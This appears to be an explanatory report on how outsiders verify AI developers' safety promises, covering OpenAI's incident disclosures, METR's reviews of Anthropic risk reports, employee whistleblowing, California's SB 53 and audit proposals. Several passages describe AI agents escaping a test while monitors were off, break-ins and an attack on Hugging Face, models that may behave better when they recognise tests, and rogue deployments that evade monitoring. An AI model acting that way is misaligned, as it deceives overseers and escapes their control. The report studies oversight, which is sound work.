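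Six business days are at least eight calendar days, which is shorter than the 15 days California allows after discovery. The second track's 12 business days are at least 16, slightly longer than California's limit. Both are much longer than New York's forthcoming 72-hour limit and California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger. But OpenAI's procedure also covers minor misbehaviour and, unlike California's, ends in publication. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those on the wiki.

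OpenAI's promise is weakest for the incidents that matter most to other people. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track, so OpenAI would probably have no fixed deadline for disclosing another attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but that legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Because the procedure is voluntary, OpenAI could also change it or decide that a case doesn't qualify.

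The two fixed deadlines are also hard to check, because outsiders who see only the publication date can't tell whether OpenAI took six business days or six months. The time taken also depends on whether the count starts when an employee first notices something or when a team assigns the case to a track. For each incident, OpenAI could publish the dates when the behaviour occurred, when somebody first noticed it and when the case entered a track. If it had done so for the events of May, outsiders would have seen that an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

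## METR's reviews of developers' risk claims

METR's work at OpenAI started from a known incident. In most of its other reviews, METR's staff read a document in which a developer, usually Anthropic, argues that its models pose little risk, and they judge whether the argument is sound.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded mainly by donations. METR states on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can operate without fees from developers.

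Under Gujarat's old audit system, factories chose and paid their auditors. METR does not depend on fees from the developers it reviews, but developers still choose whether to invite it, what to show it and whether to ask it back. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can't do its work without inside access still depends on the developer that grants it, however the evaluator is funded.

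### Arguments, evidence and practice

A reviewer can approve a developer's argument without knowing whether the developer did what the argument assumes. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from known biological weapons, for example, relied on its classifiers and on vetting the people exempt from them. To check the argument, a reviewer would ask whether the risk would be very low if both safeguards worked. To check the evidence, the reviewer might measure how many dangerous requests the classifiers catch. To check the practice, the reviewer would have to find out whether the classifiers were running on every channel throughout the period.

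In February, a competent reviewer could have approved the argument and confirmed the catch rate even though the classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms. METR did not review that part of the report. Its reviews have covered misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research, and have mostly checked arguments and evidence. METR has been fairly open about this. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

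### The 2025 pilot

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that the models would act on their own, against Anthropic's intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might impose later.

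METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on August 20 and published it on October 28. The review lists the private material Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds.

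METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its reviewers wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Another was that Anthropic had withheld nothing its researchers would consider essential for judging those abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which would make a false answer riskier because more people could recognise it.

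The reviewers then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a large company. If one in ten suitable employees would recognise a false answer and say so, interviewing one at random has a 10% chance of exposing it, while interviewing ten has a 65% chance. Volunteers who respond to their employer's request may also be less critical than a random sample.

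METR learned more from a follow-up question. Anthropic first answered that a negligible amount of training had rewarded or penalised what the models wrote in their chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake, so the person who wrote it would probably have repeated it in an interview. METR uncovered the mistake by asking for details that someone at Anthropic had to look up.

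METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also asked whether any employee had reported misconduct connected with the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety framework. This was the closest the review came to checking Anthropic's actual practice, and METR relied on the company's own answer.

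Because of a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to submit its review to Anthropic before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for confidential information and would not try to change the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and judged the redactions small, correctly marked and, on balance, justified.

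METR agreed that the risk was very low but still had three significant and nine minor objections. Its main objection was that the model might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing anything revealing in its chain of thought. An earlier version of the review had six significant and 17 minor objections, and Anthropic fixed several of the problems before either document was published. The revisions improved Anthropic's report, but they also kept readers of the final version from seeing how well the company had assessed itself before METR intervened.

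### Right conclusions with weak support

In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of a developer's risk report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately and recommends the first review.

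METR's staff read the unredacted report and other private material. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they found several supporting claims weak. Their main worry was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

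METR was also more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This was accurate, since the January break-in by an early version of the model did not happen during public use. But nobody yet knew about the break-in, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it must have seemed in March.

METR's May 8 review was harsher. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, meaning AI that does AI research itself and might speed up development beyond the company's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, relying heavily on a survey of 16 of its own staff about how they used the model. METR wrote that it did not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion".

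METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The small sample size alone is a serious problem. If 18% of all suitable staff thought the model could automate their research, a random sample of 15 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, so even a unanimous "no" could not rule out a substantial minority who disagreed.

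METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because evidence that had appeared since the model's release supported it. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have thought too highly of the company's reasoning. This matters for the next model because outside evidence may not arrive in time.

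METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, although Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A report without redactions may still withhold a lot, because a developer that summarises its private evidence instead of quoting it has nothing to redact.

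In both spring reviews, METR examined Anthropic's reasoning closely and looked at some of its evidence. It did not test whether Anthropic had followed its safety framework.

### Four developers and a silent exit

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which it made its own case about risk instead of reviewing a company's. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

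Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. Each also shared private information about what those models could do, how fast they were improving, and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

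METR could check the companies' claims about capabilities by testing the models itself, but it relied more on what the companies told it about their monitoring. A company's description of its monitoring may leave out gaps in coverage, especially ones the company hasn't thought about. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test while its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on that test.

METR could publish the report without the companies' approval because it had separated the facts from the conclusions. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the agreements gave no company a right to approve. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and in response METR made minor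 edits for accuracy and added some information.

A company could also leave the project at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Suppose ten developers join a hypothetical project with this rule, six with good internal controls and four with poor ones. After reading their private reports, three of the four with poor controls leave. The public report then covers seven developers, of which six (86%) have good controls, compared with 60% of the ten that joined.

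Readers can't correct for this if they don't know how many developers joined. A developer missing from the report might have left after a bad assessment, turned METR down at the start or never received an invitation. The argument that people should treat silence as a bad sign fails here, because it requires them to know that the silent party had something to disclose. METR could avoid this by naming all participants at the start, though fewer might then take part. Publishing only the number that joined would be a compromise, but there are so few leading developers that people would probably guess which one had left.

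The option of a silent exit can affect a report even if no company uses it. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had influenced its choices, including offering the silent exit. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

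The lack of comparisons weakens the norm of following safety frameworks. A developer may want to know whether its rivals keep their promises, and might relax its own practices if they don't, but it learns little about any particular rival from an industry-wide summary.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR begins its reports with a statement about redactions. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they have an outside reviewer's assurance that it wouldn't change the conclusions.

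That assurance depends on what the reviewer is trying to find out. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some interesting supporting details without comment. If a company had promised to monitor all of its internal agents but monitored only 90% of them, METR might reasonably decide that the gap didn't affect its conclusion, because the models weren't yet capable enough to exploit it. But the gap would be the most important fact for someone checking whether the company kept its promise.

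The terms of METR's later reviews varied. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from, so they could check the argument but not much of the evidence.

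A company's veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Readers never see blocked reviews, so they can't tell how often companies block them. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms. Under the arrangement for its recent work on research acceleration, METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

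### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR had access to. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

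METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

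Anthropic knew of the doubt, because it appears in the company's own private text. It is harder to say whether Anthropic concealed it. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, and Anthropic gave the fuller version to an outside reviewer who was likely to notice the difference, which a company determined to hide its uncertainty would be unlikely to do. But the public wording was more reassuring than what Anthropic believed, and only people with both texts could see that. They were able to tell the public on November 5, twelve weeks after the report came out.

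The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's previous report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

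Here METR came closer to checking practice, because whether a developer has crossed a threshold affects which of its own rules apply. But METR's finding was only "plausible", which can't establish that Anthropic broke a rule.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger project. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was progressing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

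METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a model can grade. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

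| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choices of which models to include and how to treat task difficulty, and those choices can move the estimate almost anywhere between no acceleration and a tripling. Brinsa reports that most alternative methods fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

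METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training as the explanation. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may not work.

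### A verdict without most of its evidence

The public figures alone don't justify much confidence in a doubling. METR based its judgement partly on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. It let METR publish a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

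Sam McCandlish, the co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

Readers have some indirect evidence about how strong the hidden material is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Outsiders have more reason to take private data seriously when it changes reviewers' minds than when it confirms what they predicted. METR also disclosed that its team was not unanimous. It would help if reviewers published their forecasts before getting access, so that readers could see how much the evidence changed each reviewer's view.

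Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish an alarming estimate is only weak evidence that the estimate can be trusted. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before can attract investors as well as worry them. The finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration is better evidence of METR's independence, since the company had little to gain from it.

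A second group of reviewers could examine the same private evidence and reach its own judgement without publishing any secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand to see the full report. Either step would let someone check METR's reasoning, roughly as the engineering colleges re-measured the auditors' readings in Gujarat, although a judgement about research progress is harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

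People who accept METR's estimate may still disagree about what it means under Anthropic's rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Anthropic's policy had referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in that later period, doubling its pace would more than meet the policy's standard.

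### From reviewing claims to checking conduct

METR has also tested safeguards directly. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and published the results in March 2026. In October another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring. Both tests found new weaknesses. They are better evidence of whether a safeguard works than any risk report, but they can't show that a company uses it everywhere it promised to.

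Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for auditing. Developers don't make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, she argues, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape control. If so, an auditor's certificate would give a private judgement more authority than it deserves, and developers should publish their evidence so that other researchers can work out better standards.

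Cotra's objection is convincing for broad claims such as "the risk is very low". It is less convincing for narrower claims, such as that a company ran a certain test before a release or kept a classifier on. A reviewer can check these claims against existing records, even while scientists disagree about how much the test or classifier reduces risk.

METR's new employee-like access at Anthropic could make such checks easier. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators could mean more checking, but it also lets a company favour the ones it finds easiest to deal with.

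METR's separate investigation of the break-ins by Claude models should come closer to checking conduct, because it concerns what happened and not just what Anthropic claimed. It has already led to the discovery of the January break-in. In early December 2026, neither METR's homepage nor its list of publications included a report on the investigation. A report's usefulness for judging compliance will depend largely on whether METR could ask what Anthropic's staff knew and which safeguards they had left off, since the agreed questions at OpenAI did not cover either.

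## Employees who report broken safety promises

The outside investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to find out what the company's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face. Employees can sometimes answer such questions. They remember who objected, how a manager replied and which meetings never took place, and much of this is never recorded in a log or system card. When a rule is disputed, they may know how the company interpreted it before the dispute. If managers are concealing a violation, an employee may be the only other person who knows there is something to investigate.

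Employees can report only the violations they know about. The classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractors' platforms for eleven months, and apparently no one at the company knew, so no employee could have reported it. Employees also see only part of a company, may be angry about a lost argument or promotion, and often can't publish the document that would prove their claim because they have a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore need to check an employee's account as carefully as the company's.

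### How often employees expose fraud

The best evidence on who uncovers corporate wrongdoing comes from research on financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. The company's own leadership exposed about a third of them. The table lists the main groups that exposed the rest.

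| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases not revealed by the company's leadership |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than auditors or the SEC, the federal agency that polices financial markets, but only about one in six. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job.

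Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies do a lot of business with the US government, and someone who reports fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers.

These figures cover only frauds that came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates that about two-thirds never do. The figures also don't measure how much fraud auditors prevent, since a company that expects its auditor to spot a false invoice may never write one. But some of the newspaper stories probably began with an employee's tip, so employees may have helped expose more than the 17% of frauds credited to them.

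Accounting fraud also has to be committed knowingly, unlike many broken safety promises. Employees are therefore likely to be more useful for exposing what an AI developer conceals than for finding errors that nobody there has noticed.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

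*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. If this is right, both the team and senior managers knew about the shortfall. Leike also wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

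The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The team lasted about ten months, so at 5% a year it should have received just over 4%, and 1–2% would be a clear shortfall. On the third reading, most of the computing power was due later, so 1–2% was on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team before the rest was due. The percentages may also be shares of different totals. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and if the company's total had since doubled, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old.

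OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In a July 2024 letter to US senators, it said it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the computing power together. OpenAI has not confirmed the staff's figures. Its quarterly budgets would show how much the team received, but not what the promise had meant.

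Six sources are less convincing if they all rely on the same information. Suppose, for illustration, that each person is three times as likely to describe a shortfall if there was one as if there wasn't. Six independent accounts would have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁶, or 729, in favour of a shortfall. If all six were repeating what one manager had told them, the ratio would be only 3. Kahn's sources probably fall in between, since they knew the same team and may have shared its grievances. But one disagreed with the others about when the problems began, which suggests they were not all repeating an agreed story.

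### Exit agreements that discouraged criticism

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement with a clause that let it take back this equity if they criticised the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. It told them they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

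Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was already changing its paperwork. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without noticing the terms. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless it had also agreed not to criticize them.

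Even if OpenAI never used the clause, the threat could keep people quiet. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is then about 10% if five people know, 64% if 50 know and 98% if 200 know. If an exit agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 50 people reports it falls to 22%. Silence from a company's staff is therefore reassuring only if many people would know about a violation and could safely report it. This is another reason to value Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees.

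After OpenAI's change, former employees have less fear of losing money if they call the company reckless. But they must still protect confidential information, so they may be unable to publish the records that would show it.

### A test of GPT-4 in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement although he expected to lose his equity. In June of that year he told The New York Times about a possible breach of a safety promise. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

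Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Kevin Roose, who wrote the story, later reported that Microsoft had withdrawn its denial and acknowledged testing GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The denial could have been an attempt to conceal the test or a spokesman's honest mistake about an old one.

Other accounts concern what OpenAI's directors knew. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a director hearing about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Windows Central reported that Altman had been present but had not shared the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report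 claims* says the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway.

According to that account, Microsoft bypassed the safeguard and OpenAI's management failed to tell its board. Only Microsoft has confirmed its part. The law firm that investigated Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023 could have clarified what the directors had heard, but Tech Brew notes that the firm produced no written report.

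### Warnings and accusations in 2026

The India story named a safeguard and an event, so a journalist could ask Microsoft whether it had happened. Another claim from 2024 was similarly specific. Three people told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Test records could show how long the tests took and which ones staff skipped, but a short test breaks a promise only if the company had committed to a longer or fuller one.

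The two best-known resignations of 2026 were mainly general warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

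Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and put the risk above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Both were confirming what people at Anthropic believe, and neither accused the company of breaking its safety framework.

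Coxon did not make that accusation either. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a race would lead it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He left after only four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that equity suggests that he was sincere, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His statement is also weak evidence that Anthropic was keeping its promises, because a critic with that much public attention had good reason to mention any violation he knew of. The evidence would be stronger if he had worked there longer or been responsible for the safeguards.

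David Robinson was well placed to compare what OpenAI said with what it did, because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay in The Atlantic, he announced that he had quit after three and a half years and wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that the company's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted AI companies to adopt the slow, careful planning and layers of backup used at nuclear power plants.

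Robinson's main example, the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing, was already public. His account adds an insider's view of the cause, which he thinks was a culture of rushing from launch to launch rather than a missing rule. If so, an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its written rules could miss the problem. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures respond to the call for more care but do not address Robinson's criticism of the company's culture.

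Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had handled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In response, the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

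Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

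Without seeing the messages and the policy, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or a safety concern. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, an outside evaluator will learn less if employees think they could be fired for talking to it. An agreement between a developer and its evaluator could specify what employees may discuss and who decides unclear cases.

### Whom California protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a violation. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a policy or contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A developer that fails to follow its own safety framework breaks SB 53.

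The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The table shows how these rules apply to invented cases.

| Who reports a broken safety promise, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect the person? |
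|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General | Yes |
| A safety tester tells a manager | Yes |
| A safety tester tells a journalist or posts on social media | No |
| A safety tester tells an outside evaluator such as METR | Not for that disclosure |
| A training researcher with no safety duties tells the Attorney General | No, though California's general whistleblower law probably does |
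| A contractor tells the Attorney General | No |

The general law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government. It now probably covers reports of many broken safety promises, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. It is less useful for reporting a danger when no rule has been broken. Neither law would much help a researcher like Coxon, who took a general warning straight to the public.

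SB 53 does not protect contractors who report problems like the missing classifiers. This is a significant gap, because the contractors on Anthropic's platforms were better placed than any other outsiders to notice that problem.

Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. These requirements could have helped with OpenAI's early warnings in May and June 2026, which did not reach people with the authority to act. In court, an employee must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

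### Federal proposals and rewards

Coxon's resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where staff could speak to them directly.

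The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law forbids the conduct. As introduced, the bill covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and workers could not sign away its protections in an exit agreement. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay.

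Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill pays people for reporting. Even if California gave a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the reward would be $300,000, which may be far less than the salary and equity an employee could lose. The SEC can pay more. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. But the tip must concern a breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about a safeguard, so the risk statements in a company's share-sale filings are a better basis for a reward than the promises in its safety framework.

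## Proposals for audits that can detect deception

A whistleblower can expose only what somebody inside the company has noticed. An outside auditor with enough access could also find lapses that nobody there knows about, without waiting for an employee to take a risk. But most audits an AI developer could buy today would be too shallow to catch a company trying to deceive the auditor.

### What a compliance reviewer would read and grade

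Homewood and colleagues worked out in detail how a developer could commission a voluntary compliance review. They compared six kinds of reviewer and found gaps in all of them. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review. An accounting firm could therefore lead the review and hire AI specialists as subcontractors.

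The reviewer then needs a way to grade the company's promises. The method that takes the least work is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, for instance as pass or fail. Outsiders can follow this easily, but two reviewers may grade the same vague promise differently. A more precise method is to translate each promise into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that either exist or don't. In Homewood and colleagues' example, a company wants to keep its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The controls include assigning two named people to monitor the safety case and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls.

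If a company promises to run a classifier on all traffic, the controls might include a list of every channel, with a named owner for each, and a daily test request through every channel. Drawing up that list might have exposed the classifier gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms before any reviewer arrived. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, so the company can leave out any control it would fail.

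Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a review, which a company can mix.

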